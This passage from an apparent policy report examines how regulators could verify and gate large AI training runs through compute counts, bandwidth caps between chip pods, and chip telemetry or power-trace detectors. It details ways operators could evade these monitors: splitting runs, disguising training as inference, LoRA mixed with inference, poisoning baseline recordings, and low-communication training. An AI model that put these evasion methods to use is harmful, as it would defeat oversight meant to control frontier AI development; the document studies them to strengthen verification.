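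**Fine-tuning.** The Commission's rule makes a developer who modifies someone else's model responsible for the modified version only if the changes took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This would help the hospital with its tumour model. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, over three thousand times the most that the hospital's eight chips could do in two weeks. Pistillo and Villalobos would set the threshold at 15 per cent, because fine-tuning significantly improved performance once it reached 14.4 per cent of the original computation.

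Suppose a firm adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP to another company's model, which took 9 × 10^25. The addition is 22 per cent of the original, so it counts under the 15 per cent rule and brings the model to 1.1 × 10^26. Under the Commission's rule the firm has no new duties, but the original developer would have to count the same work if it did it itself. The operator of a gate that adopted this distinction would need to establish whether the two companies were really independent. Even if they were, nine firms that each added 30 per cent in turn would increase the model's computation more than tenfold.

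**Abandoned experiments.** The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues all exclude failed branches from the compute count, because nothing from them enters the final weights. *Practical Principles* would count them as part of the project. The exemption is easier to apply when reporting compute than when deciding whether to authorize a run, since nobody knows during a run which branches the developer will abandon.

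An invented project shows how far the totals can differ. The figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP:

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning, with attempts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private, reusable synthetic data | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Training the reward model | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Abandoned experiments | 0 | 0 | 3 |
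| Total | 8 | 10.5 | 14 |

The model is below a limit of 10^26 operations on the first count but above it on the other two. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the reported figure, so a developer who reported 8 × 10^25 in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^26.

The flexHEG log follows none of these rules. It would add a teacher's entire training count to the count of any model trained on the teacher's outputs. If the developer in the example generated the synthetic data with an earlier model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the log would show well over 1.9 × 10^26. A gate that used the Commission's rule would need a trusted way to subtract the exempt work, and every deduction would give the developer a chance to cheat.

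### Adding unlike operations together

In a 2025 analysis written with policy specialists at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI identifies three problems with rules based on computation. The first is that a FLOP used for one kind of training may improve a model far more than a FLOP used for another. OpenAI's o1 was probably built by giving GPT-4o further training in step-by-step reasoning, which Epoch AI estimates took less than 10 per cent as much computation as GPT-4o's main training run. With this training and more time to reason before answering, the score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent. Epoch AI expects that using the same computation for more of the original training would have made almost no difference.

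The second problem is that the count leaves out work on teacher models, synthetic data and reward models. The third is that tools, such as web search or a coding environment, make a finished model more capable without further training. Epoch AI still sees value in counting, because developers allocate most of the computation in advance, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from among the largest runs. It suggests using the count to choose which models to examine, and also testing their capabilities directly.

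That advice suits a reporting rule better than an authorization requirement. A regulator can examine a finished model that was trained below the threshold, but keyholders who control only runs above 10^26 FLOP have no say over a model that stops at 9.9 × 10^25. Its developer could use the last of those FLOP for reasoning training, where each one seems to add the most capability. Weighting the kinds of training differently would reduce this advantage, but Epoch AI considers the relationship between each kind of computation and capability too poorly understood to weight them reliably.

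### Estimating the count from outside

The EU's rules rely on the developer's own figures. Keyholders who did not trust those figures and had no flexHEG hardware would need an independent estimate.

In 2026 a researcher tested how accurately a workload's operations could be counted without seeing its code. The test machine had two linked Nvidia V100s, chips from 2017 that developers once used for frontier training. A monitoring program recorded each chip's power draw, how busy its memory was, and the traffic between the two. The workloads were short training jobs on random tokens, in 91 configurations of model size, text length and other settings. The researcher kept the 88 that used the chips at least 80 per cent of the time and ran each ten times. Software that reads the dimensions of every matrix multiplication supplied the true count.

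The first estimator works from energy:

FLOP ≈ (energy above idle − energy for memory traffic − energy for link traffic − overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP

The researcher fitted the constants on a random two-thirds of the configurations, tested the estimator on the rest, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1 per cent. It fell to 12.9 per cent when power was the only input, so adding the other two signals made the simple formula less accurate. A small neural network using all three signals reached 10.4 per cent.

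The researcher then tried to deceive the monitor, without interfering with its readings or using more than twice the chip time of an honest job. Interruptions made the monitor record one run as four, but slowing the work did not hide the run. Limiting the chips' power had no noticeable effect on accuracy, while unusual model shapes and larger batches reduced it more. The strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25 per cent, and in the worst configuration the monitor's estimate was 41 per cent too low. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on honest jobs but also the easiest to fool.

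These results could understate or overstate how well the monitor works. The jobs trained on random tokens, so nobody knows whether the most deceptive configurations would produce a useful model. But one person designed both the monitor and the attacks, and a company with a large team might find better attacks. All the jobs used 16-bit arithmetic, the lowest precision these chips offer for this work, whereas newer chips can also train in 8-bit, which probably uses less energy per operation. A monitor calibrated on 16-bit work would then undercount the operations in 8-bit runs.

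### The margin a 10^26 gate would need

If the monitor can under-report, a gate has to act on a reading below the legal limit. To catch a run of 10^26 FLOP, the alarm must be set at 10^26 × (1 − error):

| Under-reporting | Alarm level needed | True size of a run that reads 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 per cent, median on honest jobs | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 25 per cent, median under the strongest attack | 7.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
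| 41 per cent, worst case in the test | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

The first two rows offer weak protection, because half of all errors are larger than the median. If honest errors fall evenly on both sides of the true value, about a quarter of runs at exactly 10^26 would not trigger an alarm set at 9 × 10^25. A longer run wouldn't necessarily reduce the error, because much of it comes from the model's configuration and persists for as long as the developer keeps that configuration.

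An alarm at 5.9 × 10^25 would cover the worst case the researcher found, but it would also stop honest developers well below the limit. If the estimate were 10.4 per cent too high, a run would set off the alarm at 5.3 × 10^25. When the alarm went off, the keyholders could ask for the developer's records and require signatures only if those showed a run above 10^26. An interrupted run recorded as four equal pieces could still reach 2.4 × 10^26 before any piece set off the alarm, and more pieces would allow a larger run.

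Comparing the reading with the developer's declared weights and tokens would catch large lies, but perhaps not a 41 per cent shortfall, which is a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues found that the two standard methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

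## Capping the bandwidth between chips so that large training cannot run

A cap on bandwidth between chips would spare the keyholders from relying on a power monitor that can read 41 per cent too low. A data centre would divide its chips into pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything outside. Each pod could still answer users' questions at close to full speed, but a training run that needs thousands of chips would spend nearly all its time waiting for data. If no pod can complete a frontier-scale run by itself, the keyholders only have to approve the joining of pods.

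The cap works because training sends far more data between pods than inference does. A chatbot service keeps a complete copy of the model in each pod, and the copies work independently, each receiving questions of a few kilobytes and sending back answers. Training also uses many copies, but after every batch of examples the copies have to average their gradients, and a full gradient is as large as the model.

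### Fixed sets and throttled networks

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the "fixed set". As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer would authorise each chip to connect only with others in its pod and would severely limit the pod's outside connection. The chips would stop working if they detected altered firmware or extra chips in the pod.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip would carry a cryptographic identity, check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data, and connect to no more than a set number of chips. Only a trusted authority could raise that limit. In a multi-party scheme, the keyholders could be that authority and sign a higher limit for an approved run.

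Both versions need changes to the chips or their firmware, and O'Gara and colleagues see several difficulties. Chips fail often, so a fixed set needs a secure way to admit replacements. An owner might route data through the server's ordinary processor instead of the restricted links, though this would be slower. An owner could also break into a few devices and use them to carry averaged gradients between pods, which would be much easier than breaking into every chip.

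In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose limiting bandwidth in the network instead of on the chip, so that the limit would work on hardware already in use. A physical switch would set the network equipment to either ordinary speed (for example, 400 Gb/s) or very low speed (for example, 1 Mb/s). Inspectors and security cameras would check the cables and the switch without needing to see the developer's code, weights or data. Scher and Thiergart would also consider putting each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone, about 500 Mb/s, might be enough to let a pod join a training run.

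### Gradients against tokens

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work out the gap for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Training produces one gradient value per weight. At two bytes each, that is 1.34 terabytes, which a group of chips holding one copy of the model must both send and receive at every step. They assume that a step takes ten seconds, and that a 72-chip group serving the finished model handles 10,000 tokens per second per chip:

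training: 2 × 1.34 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

inference: 10,000 tokens × 72 chips × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

The two figures, rounded to 10^11 and 10^6, differ by a factor of 100,000. The inputs are crude, but if each were off by a factor of ten, the figures would still differ by a factor of at least 1,000.

Scher and Thiergart did a similar calculation for Llama 3 in pods of 128 H100s. Meta's training step took about 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send 131 GB/s and receive as much. Inference would need at most 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less.

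Instead of training in the conventional way, however, a developer facing a cap would look for ways to send less data. It can let each pod train alone for many steps before averaging, and can compress what the pods send. Scher and Thiergart allow for a hundredfold saving from each method, which reduces the required bandwidth to about 13 MB/s. To slow even this run about a hundredfold, they suggest an illustrative cap of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction, slightly above the 85 KB/s that inference needs.

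Developers can also use pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes its results for every token to the next pod. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 pods under their cap could train on 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the developer compressed the traffic a hundredfold. Llama 3's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

The pod must be large enough to serve a big model efficiently. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek serves its V3 and R1 models with one group of 32 chips that processes prompts and another of 144 that generates answers. Since the first group sends large intermediate results to the second, both would have to share a pod of at least 176 chips. If these were H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would need about 45 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the pod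 could safely be that large.

### A prototype on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on hardware in a project that Scher supervised. They used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, joined by 100-gigabit Ethernet. A small program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alert if traffic crossed a threshold. They measured this traffic between the servers:

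| Workload | Traffic |
|---|---|
| Conventional training of two small language models | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Answering text questions with Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | about 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Low-communication training | almost none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |

Video generation sent less data than image generation because the chips compute for longer between transfers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 MB/s and an alert if more than 2 GB crossed the link in an hour. All the inference traffic stayed below 1 MB/s, though image generation came close at one request every two seconds. A server that ran at its peak rate for a whole hour would send 2.5 GB and set off the hourly alert.

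Loading a model caused a false alarm. A server must copy the weights into its chips' memory before it can answer requests, and this pushed traffic past the limit. Under a hard cap of 1 MB/s, a model with 70 billion weights would take 39 hours to load at two bytes per weight. At Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB/s, Llama 3 would take 75 days.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest tolerating rare bursts, or having a trusted server check the weights before passing them on. They also note that loading weights sends data in one direction, whereas training needs both, so the limiter could allow large incoming transfers while keeping outgoing traffic low. Scher and Thiergart would open the fast connection briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. Someone could cheat by using these openings to average gradients, but at Llama 3's pace each pod would train alone for nearly 28,000 steps between openings, and the experiments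 Scher and Thiergart cite went no further than 500 steps.

In the low-communication test, each server trained its own copy of an 8-billion-weight Llama model for 500 steps before the two averaged their results, a method called DiLoCo. Total traffic was about 100 gigabytes, compared with more than 10 terabytes for the conventional run. The alert still caught the run, because each exchange was far above 1 MB/s. A hard cap at that rate would also have slowed the run, since sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. Without a cap, the conventional run could move its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half.

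Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this a naive attempt at evasion. The two servers did not compress the data they exchanged. Scher and Thiergart cite a method that shrank gradients 117-fold without harming fine-tuning, and with the same compression here the transfer would take about a quarter of an hour. A small model trained this way might therefore have stayed under the cap. A developer could also avoid the alert by timing bursts to fall between the 15-second samples, until the hourly total revealed the run.

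The prototype's measurements are no better protected from tampering by the owner than those of an ordinary chip counter. All the monitoring ran as software on the developer's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It covered the main network card and the links inside each server, but not the separate networks that operators use to manage machines. They mention a parallel prototype by the engineering firm Amodo, which imposes the limit on programmable network cards. This would move the limiter out of the server's software, though the owner would still have physical access to the card.

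The test was also small. The language model that answered questions fitted on one server, so the test could not show how the limit behaves when a single copy spans many servers, as in DeepSeek's 18-server answer-writing group. The inference jobs left out some optimisations that commercial services use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test research experiments, which use much of developers' computing, or non-AI work such as weather simulation. The limit also has to suit each data centre's layout, and it cannot distinguish between models that a pod might be serving.

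By one estimate, an engineering team could install the bandwidth-limiting software in a couple of person-weeks without buying hardware. A limiter only measures how much data passes, so the traffic can stay encrypted, whereas a network tap usually records the content. The limiter could start as a voluntary measure, and regulators could later require it and check it from outside.

### A random router, and a claimed 350-fold penalty

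In August 2026 Lucid Computing, a company working on such systems, published a more elaborate design in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Its pod is a rack of 72 chips, enough to serve a model of 6 trillion weights, which the company takes as the size of a current frontier model. A traffic shaper caps the rack's outside connection at 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB/s, in each direction. A router sends each user request to a randomly chosen rack, and racks cannot contact each other directly.

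The router is meant to prevent pipeline parallelism. A model of 60 trillion weights would need about 480 terabytes of memory during training, so a developer would have to spread it over at least 16 racks, even using their slower memory. Each rack would then have to send its results to a rack that holds the next layers, but the random router would deliver only about one message in 16 to such a rack.

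Lucid Computing claims that training such a model would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. The estimate starts from the 12,000 tokens per second that each rack could process without restrictions. Every token crosses the 15 boundaries between racks twice, forward and backward, with 8 KB at each crossing after fourfold compression:

12,000 × 30 × 8 KB ÷ (125 MB/s × 1/16) ≈ 370

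The arithmetic is right, but the result is a vendor's forecast about its own design. Lucid Computing acknowledges that nobody has implemented the design or tried to break it, and an AI model generated the analysis behind the figure. The analysis makes several assumptions that favour the cheat, such as perfect overlap between computation and communication. It also identifies a serious weakness, which is that a data centre owner who chose which racks sat behind each router could group racks that held the same layers. Every message would then arrive somewhere useful, and the penalty could fall to about 25. Lucid Computing recommends that auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

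The claim also covers only models much too big for one rack. At the 8 bytes of memory per weight that Lucid Computing allows for training, the 13.5 terabytes of fast memory in a rack could hold a model of about 1.7 trillion weights. Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 are both well below that. Each rack could train its own copy of such a model and occasionally average it with the others. Random routing would hardly matter, since every rack needs the same average. Lucid Computing maintains that the cap would still stop these runs from spreading efficiently over many racks. Scher and Thiergart's rough estimate suggests otherwise, as a comparison of the three limits shows:

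| Design | Chips in a pod | Cap per direction | Highest inference traffic expected or measured | Slowdown for a run that needs 13 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttled network switch | 128 | 0.125 MB/s | 0.085 MB/s | about 100-fold |
| Two-server prototype | 2 | 1 MB/s | 0.7 MB/s | 13-fold |
| Random router | 72 | 125 MB/s | 60 MB/s | none |

Lucid Computing's racks are five or six times as fast as a pod of 128 H100s and would exchange updates more often, but even at 75 MB/s they would stay under the cap.

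The caps differ by a factor of a thousand mainly because their designers expect users to send different kinds of data. Scher and Thiergart's cap is sized for text alone, at 17 bits per token. Lucid Computing's is sized for prompts full of images, plus the overhead of encryption and web protocols. A cap low enough to obstruct low-communication training would therefore interfere with image services, while a cap high enough for those services could allow some large training runs. Scher and Thiergart propose restricting many pods to text and adding oversight for pods that handle other media.

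### The chip-to-chip limit in the 2022 export rule

The United States has already tried to restrict AI training by limiting bandwidth. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required licences for sending advanced AI chips to China and said it would refuse most applications. The controls applied to powerful chips with a total two-way bandwidth of 600 GB/s or more to chips other than memory, according to the law firm ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Fortune (2023) reported that officials chose this measure because chips with fast links are particularly suited to networking in data centres and supercomputers.

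Nvidia responded with chips that stayed under the limit. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and a spokesperson promised that it "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit (Euronews, 2022). The H800 was an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400 GB/s.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how its engineers worked around the slower links. They gave each server eight 400-gigabit network cards to carry more of the traffic between servers. During training they avoided splitting individual calculations across chips, because that needs the fastest links. They also arranged the work so that chips could compute while data was in transit.

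In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth criterion (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). It had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to its new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the think tank CSIS, connects this finding to Nvidia's reduced chips. The new rule restricts chips by their total processing performance. It also restricts them by performance density, so that buyers can't get round the limit by combining many smaller chips.

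The export rule set its limit so close to normal training speeds that Nvidia could comply by cutting the H100's links to a bit less than half their speed, and it did not cap how many chips a buyer could connect. The 125 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart propose is about three million times slower than the H800's links, so DeepSeek's adjustments would not come close to compensating. But a pod limit could also fail if training methods come to need much less communication. O'Gara and colleagues expect such advances to weaken bandwidth limits more than licences.

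### Approving connections instead of jobs

With a cap in place, the keyholders no longer have to know what a job is doing. The hospital can fine-tune its tumour model on eight chips inside a pod, and a chatbot company can run inference on a thousand pods, without a signature. A developer who wants to train on 100,000 chips has to ask for the connections between about 780 pods of 128 chips, and the keyholders sign for those pods and a stated period. They would still need a FLOP count or a strict end date to know when the approved run had exceeded its limit.

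Such a gate would raise false alarms over medium-sized training. A university group that trains on 1,000 H100s for a month uses about 10^24 FLOP and at that rate would take eight years to reach the 10^26 threshold, but it needs eight pods joined together. A regulator could allow such users a pod of 1,000 chips without approval. The risk is that someone could covertly combine a hundred of these pods into one run, using methods that tolerate slow links. Larger pods make this easier because fewer have to exchange updates. O'Gara and colleagues' adjustable cap would allow a different limit for each owner, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies.

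Even training that fits inside a pod needs data from outside. If the hospital had a terabyte of scans, sending them to its chips at 1 Mb/s would take three months, so it would need an exemption for small clusters or a scheduled fast connection. At Lucid Computing's 1 Gb/s the transfer would take a little over two hours, but that design limits each pod to inference. Developers could not train, fine-tune or debug inside it, or connect it directly to their data stores. When an AI agent needs to search the web or run code, software outside the pod would do this and send the result back as a new request. Each request would have to include the user's whole conversation, because the router may send it to a different rack from the last one. Lucid Computing expects developers to manage with modest changes to how they serve models, but researchers would need other hardware.

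A cap can also fail to block some work that counts as training. Each pod can generate synthetic data or reinforcement learning attempts on its own, as in ordinary inference, though the final training on this output would still have to fit inside one pod or cross the slow links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights and so sends much less data between pods. They leave open whether a developer could get large gains in capability from these methods under a cap.

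A data centre's owner can also undo the cap. Scher and Thiergart count this flexibility as an advantage, since a government can switch the fast links back on once it considers large training safe, but they recognise that it also makes an agreement easy to abandon. Cameras would show someone reconnecting the cables, but the network equipment would not stop a leader who controlled the building and no longer cared about being caught. Limits inside the chips would be harder to remove, though if they were permanent, the keyholders could not lift them for a run they had approved.

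## Recognising training from telemetry and power draw: three experiments of 2026

A bandwidth limiter measures the traffic on a link but doesn't directly show what the chips are doing. If a cluster keeps its fast links, the gate needs other evidence that a job is training. In three experiments in 2026, researchers looked for that evidence in chip telemetry and in the current the chips draw. All three experiments ran on real hardware, and in each the researchers also tried to disguise training as something else.

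### Why training leaves a trace

For a typical layer, the forward pass takes one large matrix multiplication. The backward pass takes two, one to find the gradient of the layer's weights and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of Nvidia GPUs ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. The forward pass showed up as a short burst of high power, and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven stretch.

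Training on a token takes roughly three times the energy of a forward pass alone. But a power meter doesn't show how many tokens a chip has processed, and a chip can use the same energy by running inference on three times as many tokens. The number of operations a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory doesn't reliably identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured this ratio in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Of 286 set-ups that involved no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

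The order and timing of the work distinguish training from inference more clearly. In training, a weight update follows one or more backward passes. The update reads and rewrites the weights but does little arithmetic, so memory speed probably limits it and the chip's power dips briefly. Inference has no weight update. It alternates between reading prompts, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, and writing answers one token at a time, which depends mostly on memory and draws less power.

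In a large run the same rhythm appears across the whole cluster, because thousands of chips stop computing together to exchange gradients. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. If 100,000 chips fluctuate independently, most of the variation cancels out and their total fluctuates only about 316 times as much as a single chip, but if they move in step it fluctuates 100,000 times as much. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which the synchronised peaks of training left about 3 per cent of the power supply spare, compared with 21 per cent for inference.

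Wang and colleagues found that inference, like training, can make a GPU's power rise and fall in regular cycles when the GPU starts a batch of requests together and finishes them at about the same time. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create patterns similar to training's across a facility, which is plausible when the requests come from millions of unrelated users.

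### Nine readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari used only readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide without slowing down. The nine readings were power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, and the traffic to and from the host computer. The researchers recorded them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, about half of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

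Their program summarised each half minute of readings in 166 statistics, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it repeated at regular intervals. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified the half minute. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics and then votes on the class. In the version meant for use, one forest decides whether the work is AI and another decides whether it is training. The second forest ignores the absolute levels of power and memory use, so that a developer cannot disguise training as inference just by running the chip at a typical inference level.

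The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time on runs excluded from its training data. It missed 1.1 per cent of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other workloads. It was at least 99 per cent accurate on each of the nine GPU models when trained only on the other eight. Accuracy was much lower when the researchers trained it on a single consumer GPU and applied it to data-centre chips, so a regulator would need examples from many kinds of hardware.

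Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds alternately inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. They ended with twenty families of disguise. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it flagged every run that used it. The harder test was to train it on all the other disguises and then present the missing one, since a real developer might use a method that no regulator had thought of:

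| Class of disguise | Flagged by a classifier trained only on undisguised work | Flagged after training on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combined disguises on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Disguises spread over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
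| Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

Training on several GPUs was harder to hide because the chips have to exchange data in a recognisable pattern. This is encouraging for a gate on frontier runs, which can't avoid such exchanges. The last row covers attackers who have obtained the classifier and studied its weak points. Some of them evaded the previous version up to 94 per cent of the time. The hardest disguise to detect combined a lot of inference with LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights. After retraining on the other attacks of this kind, the classifier flagged the LoRA disguise 43 per cent of the time and disguised full fine-tuning 87 per cent of the time.

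A regulator would have to keep the classifier secret and retrain it often. The results may also overstate how well the classifier resists attacks, since the same two researchers designed both. Their attacks used ordinary AI software, and they did not test an attacker who writes low-level code to control the chip precisely.

Some disguises raised power draw outside the GPU. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power reading with that of a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under several of the disguises, because the main processor was busy managing the disguise. A verifier who reads both meters could notice the increase.

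The experiment assumes that the readings are genuine, and ensuring this would require a protected path from the chip to the verifier. Without such a path, a verifier could test the chip directly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes timing how long the chip takes to solve cryptographic puzzles.

### A probe on the power cable

A verifier with its own sensor doesn't have to rely on the chip's report. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. The probe took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 25 non-AI tasks and 17 openly available language models of 4 to 21 billion weights. For each model they recorded inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training with several backward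 passes before each weight update.

A pair of random forests sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from the forests' own training data. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training. Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold lowered accuracy only to about 95 per cent, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

They then made 680 recordings of training in four kinds of disguise and measured the loss in training speed on four of the models:

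| Class of disguise | Training speed lost | Flagged by a detector trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the weight update | 28–56% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip down | 39–42% | 100% |
| Mixing full training with inference | 48–56% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA training with inference | 34–69% | 48–88% |

These losses would matter to a developer racing its competitors. A loss of 28 per cent would stretch a month-long frontier run to about six weeks, and a loss of 69 per cent to a little over three months.

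The LoRA disguise was hard to detect because the weight update took up only about 1 per cent of each recording, too little to change statistics computed over all five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches the recording for a single brief, deep dip in current like the one an update causes. With this rule the detector flagged at least 98 per cent of the LoRA disguises. But they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the figure does not show how well it would work against a new one. They also set its sensitivity so that it added no false alarms on the ordinary recordings, but it did add some when they set it on some of these recordings and tested it on others.

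If only frontier runs need authorization, LoRA may not be the disguise to worry about most. It adapts an existing model by training few parameters, so a developer couldn't simply use it to train a new frontier model from scratch. It matters more if the keyholders also want authority over large-scale fine-tuning.

The recordings also made detection easier in some ways. Gargiulo and Kulp chose training settings so that every recording contained at least one complete weight update. A Llama 3 training step took about 6.2 seconds, so some five-second recordings of such a run would contain no complete update, and a verifier would need longer ones. The inference examples covered only reading prompts, not writing answers, though writing answers is a large part of what a chatbot service does.

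### Checking the work against a declaration

Both detectors learn from examples of training, so they work less well on disguises that resemble none of the examples. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson instead tried what he calls a signature check, an approach Scher and Thiergart had proposed earlier. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records the chip doing it. Later, any activity that doesn't resemble the recordings raises an alarm.

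The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle, all on one H200 with a small model of 168 million weights. A program scored each five-second window of current by how much it differed from recordings of this work. The threshold was the score exceeded by only 5 per cent of separate recordings of answer-writing and idling. An alarm started when at least three of five successive windows scored above the threshold.

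Kimpson then ran the check on a day of recordings in which the chip sometimes switched from inference to training, for between 5 seconds and 4 minutes at a time. It detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, though this count includes 47 in which an alarm was already on when the episode began. In a separate test with several kinds of disguise, the check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, though it had no examples of training to learn from. Kimpson did not try LoRA mixed with inference, the most effective disguise in the two earlier experiments, and none of the disguises was designed to get past this check.

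There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and it came during the roughly 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. The chip wrote answers for only 28 minutes, with no alarms, and never read prompts. From so little data, Kimpson could rule out only rates above about 6.3 false alarms an hour for a chip that is writing answers.

An operator can disable the check by secretly training a model while the verifier is recording the chip to set the threshold, because this raises the threshold. After Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings, the check missed every window of the hardest hidden run. Declared work still raised no alarm, so a verifier would have had no reason to suspect anything. Training can also contaminate the recordings that define normal work. When it made up 7 per cent of them, the check no longer flagged full fine-tuning.

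An honest mistake can do the same damage. In one test, Kimpson used recordings of the idle chip to set the threshold but left them out of the recordings that defined normal work. The check then missed all 188 episodes and never raised an alarm. When Kimpson left the idle recordings out of both steps, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, which a verifier would have noticed at once.

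A verifier can test for silent failure by running some training openly and checking whether the alarm goes off. This would have exposed the mistake with the idle recordings, because the faulty check flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. The test would have missed the problem with the 90 seconds of secret training, since the check still flagged nearly all training that ran alone on the chip. To reveal that problem, the test training would have to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training does. Kimpson also recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings and spread them over several days. In a rough test, a check based on four minutes of recordings from one day flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

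An alarm from a signature check means the chip is doing something undeclared, which need not be training. The alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time while the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. The check suits a data centre that offers a few fixed services, such as the inference pods behind a bandwidth cap. On a general cloud service, the hospital and every other customer would have to declare and record their programs in advance, which would be a heavy burden.

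Trained detectors avoid this burden but can fail on legitimate work missing from their training examples. Kimpson used Gargiulo and Kulp's method to train two detectors on their recordings, then tested both on the new ones. The detector trained only on ordinary work missed the hardest hidden run entirely. The detector also trained on disguised runs caught it but flagged every window of prompt-reading as training. DeepSeek serves its models with 32 chips that only read prompts, and a detector with this fault could flag all of them constantly. Kimpson's version of the method was 91 per cent accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's data, compared with 97 per cent for the original, so the original detector might have done better.

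### False alarms across 100,000 chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds rare, but it is a rate for a single GPU. If each of 100,000 GPUs raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, there would be:

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour

This is about three every second. For chips generating answers, the data can't rule out 630,000 an hour. The first detector has a similar problem. If it wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of ordinary work in every half minute, about 3,060 of 100,000 chips would be flagged at any moment. Nobody could investigate them all, let alone ask the keyholders to sign for each one.

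Frontier training occupies thousands of chips at once, so a verifier can ignore isolated flags and act only when many chips in the same place are flagged together. Suppose it acts only when at least 26 chips in a pod of 128, a fifth of the pod, are flagged in the same half minute. With an error rate of 3.06 per cent, a pod doing ordinary work would have about four flags on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of 26 or more would be less than one in a trillion. A fleet of 780 pods would then average less than one false alarm in a thousand years.

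The vote would also make up for a weak detector. If each chip in a training run had a 43 per cent chance of being flagged, as with the disguise that was hardest to detect in Rahman and Tajdari's test, the pod would average 55 flags and almost never fall below 26.

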